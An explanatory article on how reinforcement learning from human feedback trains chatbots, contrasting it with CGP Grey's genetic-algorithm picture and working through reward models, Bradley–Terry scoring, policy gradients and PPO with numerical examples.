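# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how it differs from picking the best of many random models

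## What is being trained, and why do people picture many bots being culled?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their answers. Developers turn those judgements into a numerical reward, then adjust the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. OpenAI used the method for the first ChatGPT in 2022, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that have used it since. Some people instead picture developers making many bots, testing them all and discarding the failures, which is a real but different technique. Understanding the difference requires some knowledge of what a language model is and how training changes it.

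### Weights, probabilities and answers

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The probabilities depend on the numbers inside the function, called weights or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare the weights to dials on a very big machine, because changing them changes the probabilities. Training sets the weights, rather than a person setting them by hand, and they then stay fixed while people use the model.

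To produce an answer, the software samples one word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains that always taking the most probable word tends to give formulaic prose, so developers allow some randomness and adjust the amount with a setting called temperature. One model with one set of weights can therefore give ten different answers to the same question.

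Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces exactly that answer 18% of the time. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it as π(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. RLHF changes these probabilities, making some answers more likely and others less likely.

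### How training moves a weight

Training aims to raise or lower the value of a formula called the objective function, which is usually called a loss when lower is better. For text prediction, the loss on a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss on a longer text is the sum of the losses on its words.

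Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and a single job, which is to say how likely "lamb" is to follow "Mary had a little". Let the probability be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)),

a standard formula that turns any number into a probability. With w at 0, p is 0.5. The training text does continue with "lamb", so the loss is 0.69. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to w, which here works out as p − 1, or −0.5. A negative slope means that raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the downhill direction by an amount proportional to the slope. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the first two steps go like this:

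| | w | p | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| After one step | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| After two steps | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.35 | −0.29 |

If every text continued with "lamb", w would keep rising forever. But some texts continue with "trouble" or "money", and those lower w. If three texts out of four have "lamb", the average slope is p − 0.75. The weight settles where this slope is zero, at p = 0.75 (w is then about 1.1). The objective only makes the model's probability match the word's frequency in its training text.

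In a real model, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. A method called backpropagation computes the whole list in one sweep, and then all the weights change slightly at the same time. CSET describes the routine as guessing, checking and updating. The example had only one w, and the slope determined the direction of each change. Nobody tried several values of w to see which did best.

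### Why a text predictor is not yet an assistant

Training on text prediction alone produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Whether the continuation is useful depends on what usually follows similar text. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output began with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, John McCain and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same Llama weights, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

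A base model may continue an instruction instead of following it. In an OpenAI example reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University, the prompt asks GPT-3, a base model from 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with similar requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a sensible prediction, since a line like that on a web page may well belong to a list of such lines. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing what the user wants.

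A suitable lead-in helps. In CSET's example, "Now I will write a Python function" invites code as its continuation, where "Please write a Python function" may not. Sanderson and Sun describe a fuller version, in which the software places the user's question inside a script of a conversation with an AI assistant and the model fills in the assistant's lines. But a lead-in closes only part of the gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of it that OpenAI had trained further with RLHF. Human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompts to steer it towards following instructions, the judges still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Greater size did not close the gap either. The judges preferred answers from an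 InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Gradient descent can lower many kinds of loss, but it is hard to write one that is low when an answer is helpful. Text prediction has an answer key, because the right next word is already in the text, but there is no such key for helpfulness. A formula that rewards length will also reward padding. One that measures overlap with a reference answer will mark down a good reply in other words. A list of forbidden words will let a polite falsehood through and block a frank medical question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives this difficulty as the reason for using human preferences, since the aims are "complex and subjective" and simple automatic measures do not fully capture them.

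Anthropic has tried to describe in prose what it wants from its model Claude. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the resulting 20,000-word document in *Scaling Laws*, and Askell and Carlsmith say in *Claude's constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training. A person or another model still has to read an answer and judge how well it fits the document, because prose is not a loss function. The exceptions are tasks with a result that a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass its tests. Lambert treats reinforcement learning on those tasks as a separate kind of training.

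### The order of the stages

Developers therefore train a chatbot in stages. They first train it to predict text, which produces the base model. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers to a set of prompts, and gradient descent continues on those examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a reward derived from people's judgements determines which of them become more likely.

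Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, −ln p for each next word, but the text changes from web pages to demonstrations of what an assistant should write. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare answers, and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The method's weakness is that it works by imitation, raising the probability of one particular answer word by word, with no examples of what to avoid. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which works on whole responses and also uses negative feedback.

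Each training stage changes the weights left by the previous one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) calls it a common error to think of fine-tuning and RLHF as a safety filter that developers add to a neutral core and could later remove. RLHF adjusts the same weights that store the model's information about gravity, so there is no separate filter to remove.

### The builder, the teacher and the warehouse

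The picture of many bots has an unusually clear statement in "How Machines Learn", an animated video by CGP Grey, who makes explanatory films for YouTube. It was new in December 2017, when users of the website MetaFilter discussed it in *May the bots have mercy on us all* (2017). VoiceTube, a site for language learners, carries a transcript. Grey's example is a program that can tell a photograph of a bee from a picture of the numeral three. Nobody can write down rules for that, so a human programmer makes two simpler programs instead, which appear on screen as little robots, and the work proceeds as follows:

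1. A "builder bot" wires up a crowd of student bots, almost at random.
2. A "teacher bot", which has a pile of pictures and the answer key, gives them all a test. It cannot teach them anything. The students do very badly.
3. The builder puts the best scorers to one side and recycles the others.
4. The builder copies the survivors, with changes and in new combinations, and sends the copies back to the test.
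5. The loop repeats as often as necessary, with thousands of students and a million test questions.

The first survivors are just lucky, but the score needed to survive rises each round, and eventually a student appears that can sort pictures it has never seen. Grey says outright that no individual student improves, describing them as "students who can't learn, they just are what they are". The video then applies the same process to a website that recommends films, where the test score is how long users keep watching.

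Grey introduces this method as a quaint but understandable way in which bots *can* come about, and remarks that the cutting edge involves a good deal of linear algebra. In a short companion video, which VoiceTube also transcribes, he calls the method a "genetic breeding model" and says he chose it because it is simpler to explain or show. He then corrects the picture for neural networks: "No infinite warehouse. Just one student." A "dial adjustment bot" replaces the builder and turns the dial, or weight, of each connection in the student's head up or down to bring the student's answer closer to the right one.

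The correction is good, but Grey slightly misleads by comparing the adjustment to tuning a radio, where a listener turns the knob and hears whether the station gets clearer. That suggests trial and error on each dial. Backpropagation instead uses the error to calculate which way each dial should turn, for all of them together, before any has moved.

### A fair description of something else

The main video shows a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, often hundreds or thousands, which are usually random at the start. A fitness function scores each candidate, and those with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Their offspring make up the next generation. The algorithm creates them by combining the features of two parents (crossover) and altering some at random (mutation). It stops when a candidate is good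 enough, scores no longer rise, or the time or money runs out.

Each part of that definition matches something in the warehouse. The teacher's test is the fitness function, the recycling is selection, and the copies "with changes in new combinations" are mutation and crossover. Grey simplifies by keeping only the top scorers, while many genetic algorithms also keep a few weaker candidates to preserve variety. His account is accurate as a sketch for beginners. For the one-weight model above, a genetic algorithm might start with a hundred random values of w, calculate the loss for each, keep the few with the lowest loss, and generate new values near those. It would also reach 1.1, but without computing a slope.

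A commenter under Boing Boing's *CGP Grey explains how machines learn* noticed the mismatch, objecting that Grey had described a simple genetic algorithm, which is possible but too inefficient to be common. Real training, the commenter said, takes one bot with random connections and adjusts those connections according to its right and wrong answers. But the statistician Peng (2017), in *How Do Machines Learn?*, thought the video was very well done, and one MetaFilter user felt ready to explain machine learning to a parent after watching it.

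Grey's nine-minute video was not about chatbots when it was published in 2017, but by April 2023 it had a new title that mentioned ChatGPT. The blog post *How AI's, Like ChatGPT, Learn* (2023) recommended it under that title and remarked on the gap between the title and the 2017 date. Someone who found the video that way could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT was made by culling many bots, as the video describes.

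### How many people believe it?

Nobody seems to have measured how many people believe the culling story. The nearest evidence is a poll of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's website, reanalyses the data. Asked how AI systems learned to write, 39% chose the best answer, that they read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. None of these answers describes culling, so respondents who believed in it would have had to pick something else. The poll therefore shows that most people are wrong about how chatbots learn, but not how many make Grey's mistake.

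Other research does not show how common the culling picture is either, so calling it widespread would be a guess. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about three in ten Americans think of chatbots first when they think of AI, but they report on associations and awareness, not on beliefs about training. Students in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) held misconceptions such as the idea that a model searches the web, and mentions of such errors fell from 37 to 10 after they had trained a small model themselves. Lin's six misconceptions, which come from scientific, public and institutional discussion, do not include culling either. The picture does exist, and it has an attractive source. Some of its appeal is probably that a crowd of robots failing an exam is easier to illustrate than a table of slopes.

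### Four claims to check

The picture deserves a closer look in the case of RLHF, whatever the number of people who hold it. Text prediction and supervised fine-tuning have an answer for the model to imitate, and so look nothing like the warehouse. In reinforcement learning the model produces answers partly by chance and a score comes back, which does sound like a test without a teacher. Grey's story makes four separate claims, and a training method may fit one of them without fitting the rest:

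- Many models exist side by side, each with weights of its own. In the one-weight example there was a single w, and each new value overwrote the last.
- The differences between the models arise at random. Gradient descent calculates the direction of each change instead. Chance does come in at other points, because the weights of a new model start out as random numbers and sampling picks the words of its answers.
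- No model learns. A student bot keeps the wiring it was born with until it graduates or goes for recycling, while a model under gradient descent has slightly different weights after every step.
- Improvement comes only from discarding. If Grey's builder kept and copied every student alike, random changes would give the average score no reason to rise. The loss in the table above fell by half in two steps, with nothing thrown away.

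## How do people's comparisons become a reward model?

Helpfulness has no answer key, so the score in RLHF has to start from people's opinions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of answers from different chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer.

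The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make a preference pair. Developers collect tens of thousands of these pairs, often many more, and use them to train a reward model, a second neural network that scores any answer. Neither chatbot has changed at this point. The judge chose between answers rather than chatbots, and the rejected answer stays in the data as half of the pair.

### Why judges compare answers

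Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. If judges marked each answer out of ten, two of them may give the same answer different marks, and the same judge may mark more harshly by the end of the day. The researchers also used exact scores from the simulator to test whether such scores would be more useful than comparisons if people could supply them. For simulated robots, training on comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. For Atari games, neither was consistently better.

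A core intuition, according to Lambert, is that both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

Judges often record more than which answer they prefer. Some developers use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", while others use eight points so that there is no middle option. In the early Anthropic work that used the eight-point scale, each judgement was still reduced to a winner and a loser for training. For InstructGPT, judges rated every answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice. They then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so Ouyang and colleagues got roughly ten times as many pairs as they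 had prompts.

### What the instructions ask for

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the video clip "in which better things happen", and added a line or two about each task. For example, the simulated cheetah should run to the right as fast as possible. Language tasks need longer instructions. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. Judges first had to write down what they thought each summary meant, without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed.

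OpenAI asked the judges for InstructGPT to favor answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each term with examples. For instance, judges should not assume that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. OpenAI put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from judgments made with different priorities from those used to evaluate InstructGPT.

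Small choices in the instructions to judges can affect how the finished chatbot behaves. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. For example, when it was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with a statement that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened partly because they had asked judges to reward epistemic humility and the reward model had learned to do the same.

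### How often do judges agree?

Two people following the same instructions pick the same answer about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they chose at random. The judges who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and those who compared summaries agreed 72% of the time. The summary researchers agreed among themselves only slightly more often, at 73%. Agreement fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same well-trained model.

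The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement over summaries came from haste or unclear criteria, which discussion can fix, though the researchers may also have agreed because they deferred to one another.

Poor communication with judges can greatly reduce agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, judges picked the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed with their hired judges only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on the sentiment of a text. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their judges, answering their questions in a shared chat room and dismissing the weakest performers.

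Taking a majority vote of three judges on each pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But three votes on one pair take as much labelling as one vote on each of three pairs, and the team usually preferred to compare more pairs. The reward model got worse when they removed judgements that people had made with low confidence, so noisy data was still useful.

### From a choice to a number

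The step from choices to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r_A and r_B be the scores of answers A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The formula is also the one from the "lamb" example, with the gap between the two scores in place of the weight w. The loss also has the same form, −ln P, where P is now the probability the formula gave to the judge's choice.

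Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer (A) a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer (B) a score of 1.0. The gap of 1.0 predicts that a judge will prefer A 73% of the time. If the judge does choose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The slopes follow the same pattern as before. A choice of A pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27 each, and a choice of B pushes them together with a force of 0.73 each. If each score moves by half of that amount, one update gives:

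| The judge chose | Loss | New score of A | New score of B | New prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.87 | 78% |
| B | 1.31 | 1.63 | 1.37 | 57% |

The choice with the lower predicted probability causes the larger correction. As in the "lamb" example, the corrections balance when the predicted probability of A matches how often judges choose A.

### A language model with one output

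The reward model has to score answers that no judge has seen, so developers don't just store a score for each answer. They usually build the reward model from an existing language model, which turns its input text into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA). The language model's last layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with one that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number, the score. The new layer's weights start out random, and gradient descent then adjusts them together with the rest of the network's weights.

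Because the reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, each comparison also shifts the scores of other answers. This lets the model generalise, but it can do so in the wrong way. The Ramaphosa answer was more accurate than the Zuma answer, but it was also longer and more cautious, so one pair is not enough to tell which of these qualities the judge liked. Only many varied pairs can separate them, and a reward model trained on too few may reward length.

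The scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to both answers' scores doesn't change the gap, the prediction or the loss, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. A score of 3 does not mean "good", and since judges compare answers to the same prompt, the comparisons don't directly show whether a 3 on a poem matches a 3 on a tax question. Developers choose a zero by convention; Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

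### Backflips, summaries and instructions

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot or game player was training against it, and the software sent people the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as they did with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to reward with a formula, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

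Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons and thousands of hours of paid judging. Unlike the 2017 team, they collected judgements in large batches and retrained between batches. They found that doubling the amount of data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. The larger of their two main reward models was sensitive to content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

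InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, using 33,000 prompts. Its reward model had 6 billion weights, far fewer than the largest chatbot it helped to train, because training a 175-billion-weight version could be unstable. Ouyang and colleagues also found that shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit, meaning it fitted its training data too closely and did worse on new pairs. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on the same text repeatedly. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. The reward model predicted a judge's choice 72% of the time, and 70% when the judge belonged to a group whose choices it had not trained on, which is close to how well one judge predicts another.

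### Who does the judging now

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert writes that a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and that a good part of the early batches is likely to be thrown out. Answers from an unrelated model are also less useful than answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers have to collect new comparisons as the model changes. Meta did this in 14 stages for Llama 2.

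Chatbot users are a cheaper source of feedback. They click a thumb up or down, or pick between two answers, and they also react in what they type next. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 such reactions, using another AI model to classify them. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users also complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request. The researchers corrected 572 of these cases, a tiny part of the data. With the corrections, the smaller version of their reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90% of test pairs, compared with only 29% without them.

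AI models now do much of the judging. Anthropic has described having Claude write several answers to a message and rank them by how well they matched a list of character traits, then training a preference model on the rankings. An ordinary chatbot with a suitable prompt can also act as the judge, which saves collecting data but brings its own biases. Chatbots tend to favour an answer because of its position, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites, runs its AI judge twice on each pair with the sides swapped. The older design, a reward model that outputs a single number and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, is still in use. The same paper trains one, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests such models alongside general chatbots and chatbots specially trained to judge.

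Another approach is to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer would contain. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one AI model writes three to five weighted criteria for each prompt, and a second model judges the answers against them. The criteria can be wrong or incomplete. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives them from human preference pairs for tasks such as image generation, then checks whether a judge using each rubric makes the same choice the person did. It refines or discards rubrics that fail this check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric with an overall score and with code that checks exact requirements. When an openly available model wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-5, results dropped noticeably for rubrics alone but much less for the combination.

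The leading companies mostly keep secret how they mix these sources. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies do publish some details. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that when it trained Claude 4, it did nearly all of its reinforcement learning for harmlessness in chats where the model had no tools. It later added tools to those exercises.

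### How accurate are reward models?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models and AI judges on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model had to give its highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing would get 25%. The best model, a reward model from the company Skywork with only 8 billion weights, averaged 84%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general chatbot of mid-2025, averaged 80%. The hardest category was precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", where the best score was 66%.

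One category contains questions with several right answers. A chatbot asked to name a colour of the rainbow may say red or green, and a reward model should give both similar scores, well above that of any wrong answer. Otherwise, if the reward model arbitrarily preferred red, the chatbot could be trained to prefer it too.

These tests use answers that are clearly right or wrong, and everyday preferences are harder to predict. One reward model in Peng and colleagues' comparison scored 95% on the original RewardBench but matched people's preferences in 64% of pairs on another test, where guessing would get 50%. None of the ten models they compared exceeded 65% on that test. No model should be expected to reach 100%, because people often disagree with each other, but a model that reaches 65% still gives the less preferred answer a higher score in the other 35% of pairs.

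Some of the errors are systematic. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges on hard pairs, in which the better answer was plain and the worse one more elaborate. A family of judges called Laya chose correctly in 34–41% of these pairs, which is worse than chance, and in 59–62% of the pairs where the better answer was also more elaborate, so style affected them more than content did. The paper's main judge, JEV, did far better, but even when it was at least 90% confident, it erred on 8% of the hard pairs and under 2% of the easy ones. Training a chatbot to maximize a flawed score can magnify such errors.

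### What one score loses

Collecting many comparisons tends to cancel out judges' random mistakes, but not real differences in what people want. If 60% of judges firmly prefer short answers to medical questions and 40% firmly prefer long ones, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives short answers a score about 0.4 higher. The gap would be the same if every judge were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time. The scores therefore can't be used to tell a divided public from one that hardly cares, and a chatbot trained to raise its score will lean towards short answers for everyone.

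Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. Suppose three judges rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, the scores would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The formula fits best when all three answers have the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair, although the judges favor one answer in each pair by two to one.

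The choice of judges also matters. Of the 19 InstructGPT judges who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on judges it had not learned from. But those judges were hired and instructed in the same way, so the result shows little about the wider public. A larger pool seems to help. Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. However, their test had one preferred answer per pair, so it measured accuracy and not whether the models reflected minority preferences.

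Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the judges most affected by an answer, such as members of a minority group it describes. They also proposed models that could be adjusted to different groups' preferences, so that each community could use a version it endorsed. Both ideas keep information that is lost in a single average. Somebody still has to decide which groups count and how much, and the researchers acknowledged that one group's model could affect people outside that group.

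## How does the reward change the model?

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the chatbot, which has already been through supervised fine-tuning. This stage needs prompts but no further work from people. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts from customers, without demonstrations or rankings. The model being trained wrote the answers, and the reward model scored them.

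### One training step

Each step of the training goes like this:

1. The software draws a batch of prompts.
2. The model writes one or more answers to each prompt, sampling word by word as it would for a user.
3. The reward model scores every answer.
4. The software subtracts a baseline from each score. The baseline is an estimate of what the model usually scores on that prompt, and the difference is the answer's advantage.
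5. Backpropagation works out, for every weight, which direction would make each answer more likely. All the weights then move a little, towards the answers with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one.

The changed model writes the answers for the next batch. Lambert puts the usual length of training at thousands or millions of batches.

### How strongly and in which direction

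For a single answer y to a prompt x, the update is

change in weights = step size × A × ∇ ln π(y|x),

where A is the advantage and ∇ ln π(y|x) is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, a list with one slope for each weight. Averaged over many answers, A × ∇ ln π(y|x) is called the policy gradient.

The advantage is one number for the whole answer, so training also needs the gradient to determine how to change each of several billion weights. The gradient contains the effect of each weight on the probability of that answer, and the advantage scales the change. An advantage of 2 moves the weights twice as far as an advantage of 1, and an advantage of −1 moves them the opposite way.

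Supervised fine-tuning uses the gradient of the log-probability to make each demonstration more likely. Policy-gradient training computes the same gradient for answers the model wrote itself and multiplies it by each answer's advantage. The advantage is negative for answers that scored below the baseline, so the update lowers their log-probability.

The formula follows from the aim of raising the average reward, which is the sum, over every possible answer, of the answer's probability times its reward. There are far too many possible answers to add up, but a sample is enough to estimate the slope of the sum. This works because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of the sum is an average over the answers the model would write. The calculation doesn't use the slope of the reward, so the score can come from a reward model, a person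 or a program that checks arithmetic.

### Three possible answers

Suppose the question about South Africa's president has only three possible answers: Jacob Zuma, Cyril Ramaphosa, and Cyril Ramaphosa with advice to check a recent source. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, which is the baseline.

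In a simplified model, each possible answer has one adjustable number, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Increasing one logit therefore makes its answer more likely and the others less likely.

If the model writes the answer with advice, the advantage is 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. The slopes of that answer's log-probability are −0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 for the three logits, and multiplying them by the advantage gives pushes of −0.65, −0.39 and +1.04. If it writes "Zuma", the advantage is −0.7 and the slopes are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so the pushes are −0.35, +0.21 and +0.14. These lower the logit for "Zuma" and raise the other two.

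Averaging these pushes over all three answers, according to how often the model writes each one, gives a simple result: each logit changes by its answer's probability times its advantage. One step of size 1 does the following:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuma | 0.50 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0.375 |
| Ramaphosa | 0.30 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.09 | 0.349 |
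| Ramaphosa, with advice | 0.20 | 2 | +1.3 | +0.26 | 0.276 |

The average reward rises from 0.70 to about 0.90, and "Zuma" is still the most likely answer. Training has slightly changed the values of the same three logits, without discarding any answer or model.

A second step raises the average reward to about 1.11. The plain "Ramaphosa" answer, with a reward of 1, is now below average, so its advantage turns negative and the third step lowers its logit. An answer can go from above average to below average during training even though its reward hasn't changed.

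A real model uses the same weights to produce every answer to every prompt, rather than having a separate logit for each whole answer. An update that makes it more likely to name Ramaphosa therefore also affects its answers about other countries. Training on thousands of prompts can change behaviour on millions of others in this way, for better or worse.

### Why subtract a baseline?

Without a baseline, the average push in the example would be exactly the same. Subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average unchanged, because pushing every answer up equally has no overall effect when their probabilities must add up to 1.

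The baseline matters because real training uses a limited sample. The reward model's scores have no natural zero, so they could just as well be 100, 101 and 102. Without a baseline, a single "Zuma" answer would then push the model strongly towards "Zuma", and only a very large number of other answers would cancel the error. Subtracting a baseline of 100.7 restores the advantages in the table. Lambert describes this as reducing the variance of the updates, which is how much they vary by chance from one batch to the next.

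Some noise remains even with a good baseline. Suppose an answer names the right president but the wrong year. If it scores below the baseline and every word gets the same advantage, the update makes the correct name less likely too. Updates from other answers that get both right have to offset this.

### Proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train InstructGPT. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed it for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO extends the basic policy gradient with a limit on how far each batch can move the model and a second network that predicts the reward.

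The limit is there because writing answers is slow, and developers want to take several steps with each batch. After the first step, however, the answers come from a slightly out-of-date version of the model. Further steps can push too hard on old evidence. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability now and its probability when the model produced it. In a language model, each token counts as an action. The quantity to maximise is

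min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

If each answer in the example were a single token, the ratios after one step would be 0.75 for "Zuma", 1.16 for "Ramaphosa" and 1.38 for "Ramaphosa, with advice". "Zuma" would be below 0.8 and "Ramaphosa, with advice" above 1.2, so only "Ramaphosa" would contribute to another step on the same batch. Clipping applies only when a ratio has passed the limit in the desired direction. If a good answer had become less likely by accident, PPO would still raise its probability without clipping the update.

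Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the robot performed much worse after training than before.

The second network, called the value network, supplies the baseline by predicting, at each token, the reward the model will eventually receive. In the example, it should predict 0.7 before the answer begins and close to 0 after the words "Jacob Zuma". The drop gives those words their own negative advantage, so PPO can reinforce some parts of an answer and discourage others. Developers train the value network at the same time, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

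### Four networks, one chatbot

PPO as developers use it in RLHF keeps four large networks in memory, which can sound like a small version of Grey's warehouse. But the networks do different jobs:

| Network | Output | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The answers | Yes, to raise the reward |
| Reward model | A score for each answer | No |
| Value network | A predicted reward at each token | Yes, to improve the prediction |
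| Reference model | Its own probabilities for the policy's answers | No |

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and developers use it to penalise the policy for becoming too different from it. The reward model and the value network produce numbers rather than text, so they could not replace the policy. Developers don't test the four models against each other to decide which to keep. Users talk only to the policy, and developers can leave the other three out of the finished product.

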